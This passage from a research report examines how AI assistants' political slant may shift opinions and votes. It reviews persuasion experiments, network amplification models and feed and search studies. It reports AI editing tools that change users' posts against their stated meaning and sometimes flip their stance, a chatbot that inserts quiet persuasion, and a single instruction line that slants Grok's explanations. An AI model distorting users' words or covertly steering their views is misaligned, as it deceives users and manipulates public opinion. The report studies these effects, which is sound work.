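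A company that wanted to change opinion on one issue would therefore have few natural opportunities, and creating more would make its efforts easier to notice. Arguing harder could also put users off. Velez and colleagues used a second model, trained on people's preferences, to compare the quiet chatbot's replies with openly persuasive replies to the same messages. The model scored the quiet reply higher in 67% of cases.

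This limit is much weaker for a slant that runs through all of an assistant's political answers, because it can influence a user who asks about tariffs one week and housing the next without the assistant ever changing the subject. Few conversations with Claude concern elections or voting, but in late September 2026 about 5.75% of American conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues more broadly. Velez and colleagues point out that outside auditors also have more chances to detect a slant that spans many subjects.

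It is less clear how readily people accept a slanted answer to a question they asked themselves. They are likely to pay attention, and the whole answer is about their subject, unlike the brief mentions of basic income. Xu and colleagues found that search summaries about benefits had more effect on people who knew little about the issue or trusted AI. A voter looking up an obscure local proposal could easily fit both descriptions. But people who ask about politics are probably more engaged than average and harder to persuade. Researchers have yet to measure the net effect by letting people ask their own political questions of assistants that differ only in their default slant.

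### A plausible range for ordinary use

The evidence suggests that an ordinary slanted answer shifts a person's opinion by between 0 and 0.14 standard deviations immediately afterward, on a single issue they don't feel strongly about. At that size, between 0 and about 6 people in 100 change sides. The low end applies if the result with historical summaries was a fluke, and the high end applies if it was accurate. The quiet argument about basic income falls within this range, at about 3 in 100 of the people who encountered it. The range excludes the larger effects of one-sided search summaries and open persuasion because an ordinary answer is not deliberately one-sided.

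The effect on votes for well-known candidates is probably smaller. In the American presidential experiment, a model that openly argued for a candidate gained that candidate only 1.4 to 2.1 points. The default summaries of history had about two fifths of the effect of an open conversation (0.14 standard deviations against 0.36). If the same ratio held for candidates, an ordinary slant would gain a candidate 0.5 to 0.8 points. This calculation combines results from different topics and groups of people, so a range of 0 to 1 point is more sensible.

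Between a third and three fifths of a change in view remains after about a month, and about a seventh remains after five to ten months. If a conversation shifts voters' choices by 0 to 1 percentage point, 20% of voters have such a conversation, and they don't spread the change to others, the net shift in an election a month later would be between 0 and 0.12 percentage points. For an issue on which a conversation shifts views by up to 6 points, the net shift in opinion could be as high as 0.7 points.

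All these figures for persistence come from experiments in which researchers told the model which side to favour. A change caused by a mild default slant might fade faster because the reader hardly thought about it, or more slowly because later answers repeat the slant. Velez and colleagues' experiment is the closest to a long study of everyday use, but it tested one inserted argument rather than a default slant. They planned another survey four weeks after the experiment ended but cancelled it because the initial effect was so small.

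There is even less evidence about real votes. Lin and colleagues asked people how they would vote, but some may not have voted that way. Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiments showed that changes in attitude do not reliably predict what people do. Public voter files show who voted, so researchers could check whether an assistant affects turnout. But ballots are secret, so to learn which candidate gained, researchers would have to ask people afterwards how they voted, or compare election results between places where people used different versions of an assistant.

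## How slant spreads from user to user

A slanted answer can reach people who never asked for it. A reader of the tariff answer might repeat its figures to a friend, and a user who has an assistant polish a post shares the assistant's wording with every follower. Many people use the same AI to edit what they write to each other, so if its edits lean one way, they can pick up the slant from each other's posts and pass it on in their own.

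### What happens to a post when an AI improves it

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families. They gave the models texts that people had written on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control, nuclear energy and Donald Trump. They asked the models to keep the user's voice and meaning while improving a social media post or turning a one-sentence argument into a post.

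To check whether the meaning had changed, the researchers scored every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). They used embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each topic, they calculated one average list for human texts in favour and another for human texts against. A new text's score depends on which average it is closer to, and by how much. The final score combines the scores from five embedding models, with more weight on the more accurate ones. This score placed human-written posts on the correct side about 87% of the time, and one-sentence arguments about 90% of the time.

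An edit's slant is the post's score after the edit minus its score before. On most topics, the average score moved in one direction, and that direction was largely the same across model families. Clearer writing alone would not explain this, because it would have moved posts in favour up and posts against down by similar amounts. According to The Next Web's *AI writing tools can subtly steer public opinion, Oxford study finds* (2026), edits made posts more supportive of feminism, gun control and legal marijuana, and less supportive of the death penalty and atheism. A few combinations of model and topic had no clear slant.

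These averages leave out posts that changed sides, because users would probably not publish a post that contradicted their views. Such reversals were common on some topics. Gemma 3 12B turned 61% of the posts against feminism into posts that scored as in favour, but reversed fewer than 1% of the feminist ones. GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model, reversed 19% and 1% respectively. A Llama model rewrote a post with the hashtag #AbortionIsMurder so that it ended with #ProChoice.

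Gemma's edits moved posts towards both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so the slant in editing is not simply a lean to the left. Tone may explain part of this, since the edits are often upbeat and enthusiasm about a person looks like support. But the scores also reflect political differences. When the researchers told Gemma that it held conservative views, its edits became more favourable to Trump and less favourable to Clinton.

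A model's stated opinion is a poor guide to how it edits. Tsirtsis and colleagues had each model write a statement of belief on every topic and scored the statements in the same way. The scores had a correlation of 0.41 with the slant of the model's edits, which means that stated opinions account for only about 17% of the variation in slant. On atheism, the models made favourable statements but edited posts against it, which a political questionnaire would not have revealed. The published examples suggest that this happens because some atheist posts mock religion, and a model that removes the mockery can remove the atheism too. For example, one writer declared that Jesus "wasn't real", and Gemma's version praised his influence on history.

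### What people do with the edits

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested AI writing on human writers and readers instead of classifiers in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. British adults wrote a paragraph on a political proposal. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version from their rating of the proposal, their notes or their full paragraph. Participants could edit the AI version until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23% of the time. In 63% of cases, they preferred it to their own paragraph.

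Readers who didn't know about the AI rated writers 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale when the AI had helped them. The AI therefore pushed people away from the middle. In an evenly split population, these shifts would largely cancel out on average, though each side might come to think the other is more extreme than it is.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found a shift towards neutral positions instead. They asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Neutral essays were nearly 70% more common among those who let a model write much of the text, but these people had chosen to do so and might have differed from the others anyway. In a separate test, three models edited 86 student essays about self-driving cars and shifted them all in the same direction, even when asked only to correct grammar. One student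 had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for such cars, and a model correcting the grammar added "until we can implement them efficiently".

The tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. Arguing for a writer's stated position calls for firm wording, while an open question lets a model discuss both sides. Any movement towards one side, as in the experiment by Tsirtsis and colleagues, matters most for a population's average opinion.

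### How a slant can grow in a network

To find out what such edits could do to a population, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard mathematical description of how people influence one another. Each person starts with an innate view between 0 and 1. In every round, they form a new view by averaging their innate view with their neighbours' views, as these appear after the AI has edited them:

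new view = λ × innate view + (1 − λ) × average of neighbours' edited views

edited view = m × original view + (1 − m) × ν

The weight λ measures a person's stubbornness. The AI does not change a view at its neutral point, ν, but pulls every other view towards ν with strength 1 − m.

Suppose that the average view of a tariff is 0.4, the AI's neutral point is 0.7, λ is 0.3 and m is 0.9. Editing raises the average view in people's posts to 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.43, so the first slant is 0.03. Readers give their neighbours' posts a weight of 0.7, so their own average rises by 0.021. When they write the next round of posts, editing preserves 90% of that rise and readers again give the posts a weight of 0.7, so 63% of it carries over, adding about 0.013. Each later round adds 63% of what the previous one added, and the total rise approaches 0.021 / (1 − 0.63), or about 0.057. The average view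 therefore settles at about 0.457, and its total rise is nearly twice the first slant.

The ratio of the final shift to the first slant is the amplification factor:

amplification factor = (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

The top of the fraction is the weight people give to one another's posts. The bottom is the share of a shift that disappears each round, partly because people return to their innate views (λ) and partly because the AI's pull weakens as opinion approaches its neutral point ((1 − λ)(1 − m)). In the example, the fraction is 0.7 / 0.37, or about 1.9. The formula assumes that everyone is equally stubborn and has as much influence on others as others have on them, as in a network of equal friendships.

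Stubbornness can turn amplification into its opposite. The table keeps the other values from the example.

| Weight on one's innate view (λ) | Amplification factor | Final shift from a first slant of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 0.142 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.057 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.027 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.007 |

The final shift can be small even when the factor is high. If the AI pulled five times as hard (m = 0.5), the factor would fall to about 1.1, but the first slant would be 0.15 and the final shift 0.16.

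The amplification comes from editing posts in every round. If an assistant changed people's innate views once, in private conversations, the population's average in this model would move by exactly that amount. Network amplification in the net-shift formula would then be 1, so multiplying the effect of private answers by the factor for edited posts would be a mistake.

### Simulations on real networks

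Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran the model on real networks from Twitter, Facebook and Google Plus, replacing the constant pull with a curve fitted to Gemma's edits. The Twitter network has about 81,000 users and 1.8 million follower links. In a typical run, a random 60% of users had the AI edit every post, 40% of users started in favour, and λ averaged 0.3.

On abortion, the average view stayed on the "against" side without AI and became more favourable as more people used it. The shift was largest when the population was almost evenly split and the AI favoured the smaller side. In the most extreme case, the shift was 8.9 times the initial slant. That case seems unusual under the simple formula, where the factor stays below (1 − λ)/λ for any m, so a factor of 8.9 requires people to give their innate view a weight of at most about 10%. This limit applies only roughly to the simulations, which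 use uneven networks and more complicated edits.

An adoption rate of 60% is high but not absurd for a single platform. Moore (2026), in *Study finds nearly half of all LinkedIn long posts are AI-generated*, reports a share of just under 50% for long posts. But people can use many tools to write posts, and LinkedIn has dropped the post-improvement feature it had offered for more than two years.

### How realistic the assumptions are

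Stubbornness (λ) matters most, and the researchers assumed values for it instead of measuring it on these topics. At λ = 0.3, someone who starts at 50 on a 100-point scale and hears only arguments for 100 would move 35 points in one round. In the persuasion experiments described earlier, one conversation with an AI arguing for one side moved people about 9 to 14 points. A move of 10 points would correspond to a λ of 0.8, at which the network shrinks a slant to a quarter of its original size. Hearing the same view from many friends may move people more than one conversation with an AI, so the true λ could be lower.

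The main simulations also keep each person's stubbornness fixed. In an extended version, people became less stubborn as their neighbours' views moved away from their own, and less likely to use AI as their own views became more extreme. Tsirtsis and colleagues report larger shifts when stubbornness changed less and AI use fell faster. This is puzzling, because the main simulations produced larger shifts when people were less stubborn and more of them used AI.

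The assumption that users accept every edit is more realistic. Few of the writers in Röttger and colleagues' experiment changed the AI's text, and a pop-up warning that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme made no clear difference. However, those writers received an AI paragraph for every proposal, whereas ordinary users write many posts without help.

Text classifiers may exaggerate how much an edit changes what readers understand. Their score measures how confidently they can place a text on one side, not how strongly its writer feels. In one example, a Clinton supporter jokingly asked Clinton's campaign to stop sending emails and used a hashtag promising to vote for her anyway. The polished version put the promise in the main text, and the score rose from 0.72 to 0.98, although a human reader would have known from either version how the writer planned to vote.

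In Röttger and colleagues' persuasion test, an AI-assisted paragraph moved human readers slightly further towards its position than the same writer's own paragraph did, by 1.4 points out of 100. The difference was 2.9 points where the AI had most changed how the writer came across, and there was no clear difference where it had changed little.

The model assumes that nobody argues back, reads a newspaper or stops listening to a friend who seems to have changed. Real platforms offer some correction. On X, users can write Community Notes, which add context to misleading posts once people with differing views rate the notes as helpful. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 69,157 posts that users had asked X's assistant about. Only 4.9% of these posts received a note of any kind, and the first helpful note typically appeared 21 hours after the post. Notes are also designed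 for misleading claims, so they would rarely correct an accurate post with a slanted emphasis.

The model could underestimate the effect because it lets an edit influence a post's readers but not its writer. Writers' attitudes can shift too, as they did in the autocomplete experiments in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. An assistant can also influence which subjects a writer mentions. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), a critical assistant often suggested addiction, bullying and loneliness, while a positive one suggested global connectivity, and the people using them covered a narrower range of topics than those writing alone. In the same way, a post about tariffs could end up without its sentence about factory jobs.

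Amplification is therefore possible, but its size on a real platform is unknown. Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large study of real users to measure it.

### One line in Grok's instructions

An AI can also mediate between people by explaining one person's post to others. On X, users can press a button labelled "Explain this post" to have the assistant Grok add context. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated this feature from X's published instructions and tested it on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion. In each of five runs, Grok wrote three short claims about each post, for a total of 1,170 claims. Another model, GPT-5.4, classified each claim as pro-choice, pro-life or neutral.

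For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the writer's side and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported it and only 4% opposed it. After allowing for repeated claims about the same posts, the researchers estimated that support was 24 percentage points higher for pro-life posts, with an interval from 9 to 38.

X's instructions contained four guidelines on content, so the researchers left out each one in turn. The third was to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". ("Based" is internet slang for being unafraid of unpopular opinions.) This line accounted for about 20 of the 24 points, and without it the remaining difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

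The line does not mention abortion, so someone who read X's instructions could easily miss its effect on the subject. The test is limited because the posts were about ten years old and covered a single topic, and because an AI judged the claims. But the researchers changed only one line, so their results are good evidence about what caused the slant in this test.

Instructions seem to be better at adding a slant than at removing one. The conference abstract of *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* describes such slants as easy to control through a model's instructions. Yet the models in the editing experiment slanted text despite instructions to preserve the user's meaning. Röttger and colleagues also told a model about its tendency to make writers seem extreme, with no clear improvement. When they instead generated several versions and used other models to choose the one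 closest to the writer's own stance, the distortion fell by more than half. The share of writers who preferred the AI's text also fell, from 59% to 49%, so a company that makes its editing more faithful may make it less popular.

It is unclear how far Grok's explanations spread. Users can also tag Grok in a public thread, and Bobek and colleagues found that its typical public reply got only 44 views and no likes or reposts. About 38% of these exchanges concerned politics, but 77% of the users asked only once. The "Explain this post" button gives an explanation to any reader who presses it, so its influence probably depends more on how many people use it than on how many share the answers.

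### When AI help keeps opponents talking

AI that suggests messages during a conversation can also bring together people with different opinions. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2026) tested this with 711 Americans in 80 online sessions. Participants discussed a divisive topic in groups of three or four and could change groups after each of four three-minute rounds. Some received no help, while others received messages written by GPT-4o, which they could send, edit or ignore.

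Huq and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to reinforce some participants' own stances, even if they were divisive. For other participants, it also acknowledged the rest of the group's points and looked for common ground. The researchers then measured segregation on a scale from −1 to 1, where higher values mean that people mostly share a group with those who agree with them. Segregation fell by 0.135 over the session with the cooperative suggestions. The one-sided suggestions did not clearly change segregation compared with no help, but the gap between groups' average opinions grew faster.

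The cooperative version seems to have worked by keeping conversations friendly. Without help, people's messages became less positive as their group's opinions grew more diverse, and the suggestions mostly prevented this. Simply showing participants the same advice on screen did not reduce segregation. People wrote most messages themselves in both versions, but when they used an AI message, they sent it unchanged 96.3% of the time.

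Unlike the simulations that produced the amplification results, this experiment involved real people, but it measured something different. Only 6.4% of participants changed their stated opinion at any point, so segregation fell because people chose different groups, not because they came to agree. The sessions were also short, and the participants were strangers.

Less segregation would not necessarily protect a population from a shared slant. The amplification formula has no term for who talks to whom, so under its assumptions the average shifts just as far in a mixed network as in a divided one. An assistant could keep supporters and opponents of the tariff talking to each other while its edits moved both groups towards its own neutral point.

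## What research on feeds and search engines shows

Nobody has measured how an AI assistant affects the opinions or votes of a whole population. The best comparison comes from two older products, social media feeds and search engines. A feed is the stream of posts that a platform shows each user. Facebook and Twitter have tested changes to their feeds on millions of people at once, and independent researchers have altered the feeds of a few thousand volunteers. Search engine studies have mostly used imitation sites, but they directly test how much the order of information matters.

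### A reminder to vote

Nearly every adult American who logged in to Facebook on 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, saw a message from the company encouraging them to vote. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) report in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* that about 60 million users also saw the faces of up to six friends who had pressed an "I Voted" button. A randomly chosen group of about 611,000 people saw the message without the faces, and another 613,000 saw no message.

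The researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the faces than among those who saw no message. Without the faces, the message had no measurable effect. An increase of 0.39 points among 6.3 million people is about 25,000 votes. The records came from states with about 40% of the country's registered voters, so the national figure is about 60,000.

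Most of the extra votes came from friends of the people who saw the message. For each close friend who received it, a user was 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote. Bond and colleagues identified close friends by how often two people interacted on Facebook, and the average user had about ten. Other friends had no detectable effect. Close friends added an estimated 280,000 votes to the 60,000 direct ones, and the total of 340,000 was 0.14% of the voting-age population and nearly six times the direct effect. This ratio resembles network amplification, though for turnout rather than opinion, and it comes from real behaviour instead of a simulation. But the message worked by showing people what their friends had done, so the ratio may not apply to other kinds of influence.

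These counts are uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the direct effect runs from about 0.06 to 0.72 points. Facebook repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election, and Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, found an increase of 0.17 points, too small to distinguish from chance. When they took into account whether people had voted in 2010, the estimate rose to 0.24 points, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.44. They estimated a total of 270,000 additional votes, two thirds of them through friends. Phone notifications had prompted some people in the message group to log in, so comparing only those who logged in would have been unfair. The researchers instead included everyone they could match, which diluted the effect.

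Neither experiment favoured a party. If 52% of the 340,000 extra voters in 2010 had supported one party and 48% the other, the message would have changed the national margin by only 13,600 votes. Facebook could have prompted only one side's supporters, a tactic the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain has called "digital gerrymandering".

### The order of search results

In a 2015 study, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson tested whether the order of search results could change votes. Epstein (2023) reprinted the study in *America's Digital Shield*, written testimony to the US Senate. The researchers ran three laboratory experiments in San Diego, each with 102 people. Participants read short biographies of Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the main candidates in Australia's 2010 election, and said whom they would choose. They then spent up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine. Everyone in an experiment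 had the same 30 results, but one group saw the pages most favourable to Gillard first, another saw those most favourable to Abbott first, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither.

In the first experiment, the number of people choosing the favoured candidate rose by 48.4%. In the second, the researchers disguised the bias by moving one page that favoured the rival up to fourth place, and the number rose by 63.3%. These figures are percentages of the candidate's initial support, not percentage points. If half of a group supports the candidate at the start, a 48.4% rise means that about 24 people in 100 switch.

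The effect also appears on issues, though it is smaller. In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) used the same method with questions about artificial intelligence, fracking and whether people are born gay. Support for the favoured view grew by 25.0%, 30.9% and 17.8%, respectively. On artificial intelligence, the number of supporters rose from 124 to 155 of the 246 people who saw biased results, a shift of 12.6 percentage points.

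Epstein and Robertson also ran an experiment during India's 2014 national election, with 2,150 participants according to Communications of the ACM. Epstein (2016), in *The power of Big Data to control the outcome of elections*, reports that 99.5% of them showed no awareness of the bias. But in the San Diego experiments, at least, the researchers counted people as aware only if they said something about the rankings had bothered them and described it in terms that suggested bias, so anyone who noticed the bias but didn't mind it would have counted as unaware. In Epstein and Li's experiment on artificial intelligence, 38.2% of participants noticed the bias.

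Epstein and Robertson concluded that a search company could decide many close elections. They multiplied the share of voters who are undecided and online by the share of those voters whom biased rankings can sway. If 10% of voters are undecided and online, and biased rankings sway 10% of them, then 1% of all voters switch and the margin changes by two points. But this calculation doesn't account for how much of the change lasts until election day. If only 40% of it lasted, the margin would change by 0.8 points.

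It also assumes that a real search engine would be as biased as the imitation one, which ranked pages strictly from the most favorable to one side to the most favorable to the other. Most participants had no stake in the election or no firm view of the issue, and they gave their opinions again as soon as they finished searching. The experiments are good evidence that order alone can influence undecided people, but poor evidence of how many votes any existing search engine has changed.

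An older study of television, cited by Epstein and Robertson, used real votes. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan found that conservative votes increased when the Fox News channel entered a local market. They estimated that its coverage shifted 10,757 votes in Florida in 2000, when George W. Bush won the state, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

### Which parties Twitter's algorithm favoured

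In 2016 Twitter introduced an algorithm to select and order the posts in its main feed. As a control group, it kept 1% of users on the old feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) compared the two feeds between April and August 2020. The sample had about 46.5 million users with the algorithm and 11.6 million without it, according to The Conversation's *Twitter's algorithm favours the political right, a recent study finds*.

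The researchers counted how many users in each group saw posts by elected politicians in seven countries. An amplification of 0% meant that a party's posts reached the same share of both groups, and 100% meant that they reached twice as large a share of the group with the algorithm as of the group without it. In six of the seven countries, the main right-wing party was amplified more than the main left-wing one. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In Germany the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

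For individual politicians, however, Huszár and colleagues found no significant link between party and amplification. Both findings can be true because audiences overlap. Suppose two politicians from the same party have separate audiences of 100 people each, and the algorithm brings each of them 50 more. If those are the same 50 people, the party's audience grows by 25%, from 200 to 250. If they are different people, it grows by 50%, to 300. Each politician's audience grows by 50% in both cases, so an audit that examined accounts one at a time would miss the difference.

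Huszár and colleagues don't know why the right gained more. They also expect their figures to be too low, because people in the holdout group still saw posts that users of the algorithm had shared. Their study measured what people saw, so it can't show whether anyone's views changed.

A feed can also favour different sides for different users. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* found that the algorithm made posts by far-left accounts 21.8% more visible to far-left users who followed them, though this estimate is rough because it comes from only 51 users. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* found that ranking by engagement, such as likes and replies, favoured partisan posts and posts hostile to the other side. The posts it selected made readers feel 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents than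 posts in a chronological feed did.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

During the 2020 presidential election, academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to test whether changing people's feeds would change their attitudes. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 Facebook users for three months. For a randomly chosen half of them, Facebook moved down posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. Such posts fell from 53.7% to 36.2% of what these users saw.

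Nyhan and colleagues found that showing people fewer like-minded posts had no measurable effect on any of eight main outcomes, including hostility towards the other party, extreme views and belief in false claims. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, and seven of the eight estimates were no larger than 0.03. People who saw fewer like-minded posts were more likely to click on, like or share the ones they did see.

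*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes another experiment, in which some Facebook and Instagram users got a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. Their political knowledge, views on issues and feelings about the other party did not change significantly.

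Meta's involvement in Nyhan and colleagues' study is a concern, but the academics who worked on it took no money from the company, had the final say on the analysis and published their plans in advance. Meta could not block the results. A more serious limitation for studying slant is that the experiment did not push everyone in the same direction, as a shared slant does. It showed liberals fewer liberal posts and conservatives fewer conservative ones, which made it a good test of whether like-minded posts drive people apart.

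### Field experiments on X

Researchers can now change what a platform's users see without the platform's permission. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) built a browser extension that reordered the feed on X, formerly Twitter, as people used it. *Science* published the study in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and counted it as hostile if it had at least four.

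The study included 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024. After three days with their feeds unchanged, some participants saw far fewer hostile posts for a week and others saw more. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), those who saw fewer felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group did (interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees cooler than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties.

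One treatment cut the hostile posts people saw by 91% and the other raised them by only 23%, yet the two effects were about the same size. Adding a hostile post therefore seems to have had more effect than removing one, but the intervals are wide, so this could be chance. Participants also felt angrier and sadder while scrolling through a more hostile feed, but a survey the day after the study showed no lasting effect on their emotions.

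Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, studied the algorithm X actually used. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the experiment tested both switching the algorithm on and off.

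People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one ended up 0.12 standard deviations more conservative than those who stayed on the chronological feed, on an index of all questions about policy and current events. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Party loyalty and feelings about the other party didn't change.

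Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on opinions. Gauthier and colleagues argue that this is because the algorithm had already influenced whom people followed. It showed users more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organisations, and people who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists. Posts from those accounts still appear in a chronological feed after the algorithm is switched off. But people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure, and only about 1,200 of them took part.

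### Why the results conflict

The table compares the field experiments that measured voting, opinions or feelings.

| Experiment | Change | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2010 (Bond and colleagues) | A message with friends' faces | 1 day | Turnout up 0.39 points |
| Facebook, 2012 (Jones and colleagues) | A similar message | 1 day | Turnout up 0.24 points |
| Facebook, 2020 (Nyhan and colleagues) | A third fewer like-minded posts | 3 months | No measurable change in attitudes |
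| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 (Guess and colleagues) | Algorithm off | 3 months | No significant change in attitudes |
| X, 2023 (Gauthier and colleagues) | Algorithm on | 7 weeks | Opinions 0.12 SD more conservative |
| X, 2023 (Gauthier and colleagues) | Algorithm off | 7 weeks | No significant change in opinions |
| X, 2024 (Piccardi and colleagues) | Fewer hostile posts | 1 week | 2.11 degrees warmer towards opponents |
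| X, 2024 (Piccardi and colleagues) | More hostile posts | 1 week | 2.48 degrees cooler towards opponents |

Much of the conflict between the experiments comes from comparing different outcomes. Voting is a single act, and a reminder on the right day can be enough to prompt it. Opinions about current events are easier to change than party loyalty. The University of St.Gallen, where one of Gauthier's co-authors works, suggests that party loyalty may take much longer than a few weeks to shift. Gauthier and colleagues' results on party loyalty agree with those from Facebook. The remaining conflict is over feelings towards opponents, which changed in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment but not in the others.

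The treatments also differed. Political posts made up about 7% of the typical Facebook user's feed in 2020, compared with roughly half of the posts Gauthier and colleagues collected on X. Nyhan and colleagues' change removed about one uncivil post a day from people's feeds, while Piccardi and colleagues moved 22 hostile posts a day further down the feed for the typical participant in the group that saw fewer. An experiment that hardly changes how much hostility people see is unlikely to change how they feel about their opponents.

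Switching off an algorithm is also a weak test of its earlier effects. Most of the Facebook users had spent years with the algorithm, which could already have influenced their opinions and the accounts they followed. If Gauthier and colleagues had studied only people who already used X's algorithm, they would have found no significant effect on opinions. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot capture the effects of earlier use.

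All these trials were short, and most changed only a few people's feeds, so participants' friends kept posting what they would have posted anyway. If a platform changed every feed, users would also see posts by people whose views had shifted. In the 2010 turnout experiment, less than a fifth of the extra votes came directly from the message, so a study that did not count friends' votes would have missed most of the effect. But a larger or longer change could have a smaller effect than expected if people got used to it or went elsewhere for political news.

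An experiment that finds "no effect" may have been too small to detect an effect that could matter in an election. Nyhan and colleagues calculated that a sample of about 24,000 could reliably detect a change in vote choice only if the change was at least 1.6 percentage points. An ordinary slanted answer plausibly changes votes for a well-known candidate by between 0 and 1 point, so an experiment of that size could easily miss the effect. Facebook could detect a change of 0.39 points in turnout because it had millions of users and public records of who had voted.

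### What carries over to assistants

The turnout experiments confirm that a tiny effect per person can add up to hundreds of thousands of votes, but the mechanism probably doesn't apply to assistants. Facebook's message raised turnout only when it showed friends' faces, which an assistant's answer normally doesn't include. An assistant that only reminded its users to vote might have no more effect than Facebook's message did without the faces.

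People can easily miss a change in what a product shows them. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, 74% of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X. A voter who asks an assistant about a tariff has even less evidence of a change, because the answer comes without a list of alternatives. A determined reader can still find the pages that a search engine ranks low, each with its own author, but an assistant writes a single text, and the reader can't scroll down to find the facts it omits.

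In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of giving people single answers instead of lists of search results. Participants who knew little about Australian politics asked a simulated version of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, about the candidates Gillard and Abbott. A single biased answer increased support for the favoured candidate by more than 40%, and several answers with the same bias increased it by more than 65%. In a related experiment, people clicked on fewer search results when a box above the results gave an answer.

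These effects are large, but the answers were unusual. One of the boxes began by stating that Gillard "is the better candidate", which today's assistants rarely say. The participants also barely knew either candidate. The experiment shows that people will accept a direct recommendation when they know almost nothing else about the candidates, which is more typical of a local judicial race than of a presidential election.

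Trust may make an assistant more persuasive than a feed. People who scroll past a post by a party activist can see who wrote it and discount it. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* suggests that search engines earn trust by answering simple questions correctly. Someone who looks up the capital of Kentucky and finds the right answer at the top learns to trust the top result, and then trusts it just as much on a question of opinion. Assistants also answer many simple questions correctly, so people could learn to trust them in the same way. But users can lose that trust. People whose chatbot quietly argued against their views on basic income rated it as more biased.

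Most people see political posts in a feed far more often than they ask an assistant about politics. Piccardi and colleagues' participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, about a third of them on politics or social issues. At that rate, a user would see about 2,500 such posts in seven weeks, the length of the experiment that moved opinions by 0.12 standard deviations. But people who ask an assistant a question want the answer, and they probably read it more attentively than a passing post. In the experiment with historical summaries, reading GPT-4o's default version instead of Wikipedia's was enough to produce a difference of 0.14 standard deviations, though that result is less secure. An assistant may therefore have a larger effect than a feed per exposure but a smaller one over a month.

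Of these findings, the lasting effect of X's algorithm probably applies least to AI assistants. It seems to have depended on the accounts people followed, and people don't follow accounts on an assistant. If a provider corrected a slant, the next answer would be free of it. Opinions that users had already formed could last, as could anything they had posted under its influence.

X's algorithm is the closest match to an assistant that gives everyone the same slant, because it increased the share of conservative posts in the political content shown to Democrats, Republicans and independents. The change in opinions came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved, though the sample was too small to be sure of this difference. If the difference is real, and if assistants work the same way, a slant to the left would mostly move people who already lean left or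 have no party. The average opinion would shift, and the parties would move further apart on the issues.

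## The argument from unequal power over public opinion

Twitter's algorithm changed what tens of millions of people saw, and a company can change an assistant's political answers just as centrally. Some philosophers object to power of this kind even when its holder uses it fairly. Applied to AI assistants, their objection has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Each nudge in an assistant's answers is individually legitimate.
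2. The tests for a single conversation do not cover how citizens share power over collective decisions.
3. Because the answers have a common source, whoever sets the assistant's behaviour can influence many citizens at once.
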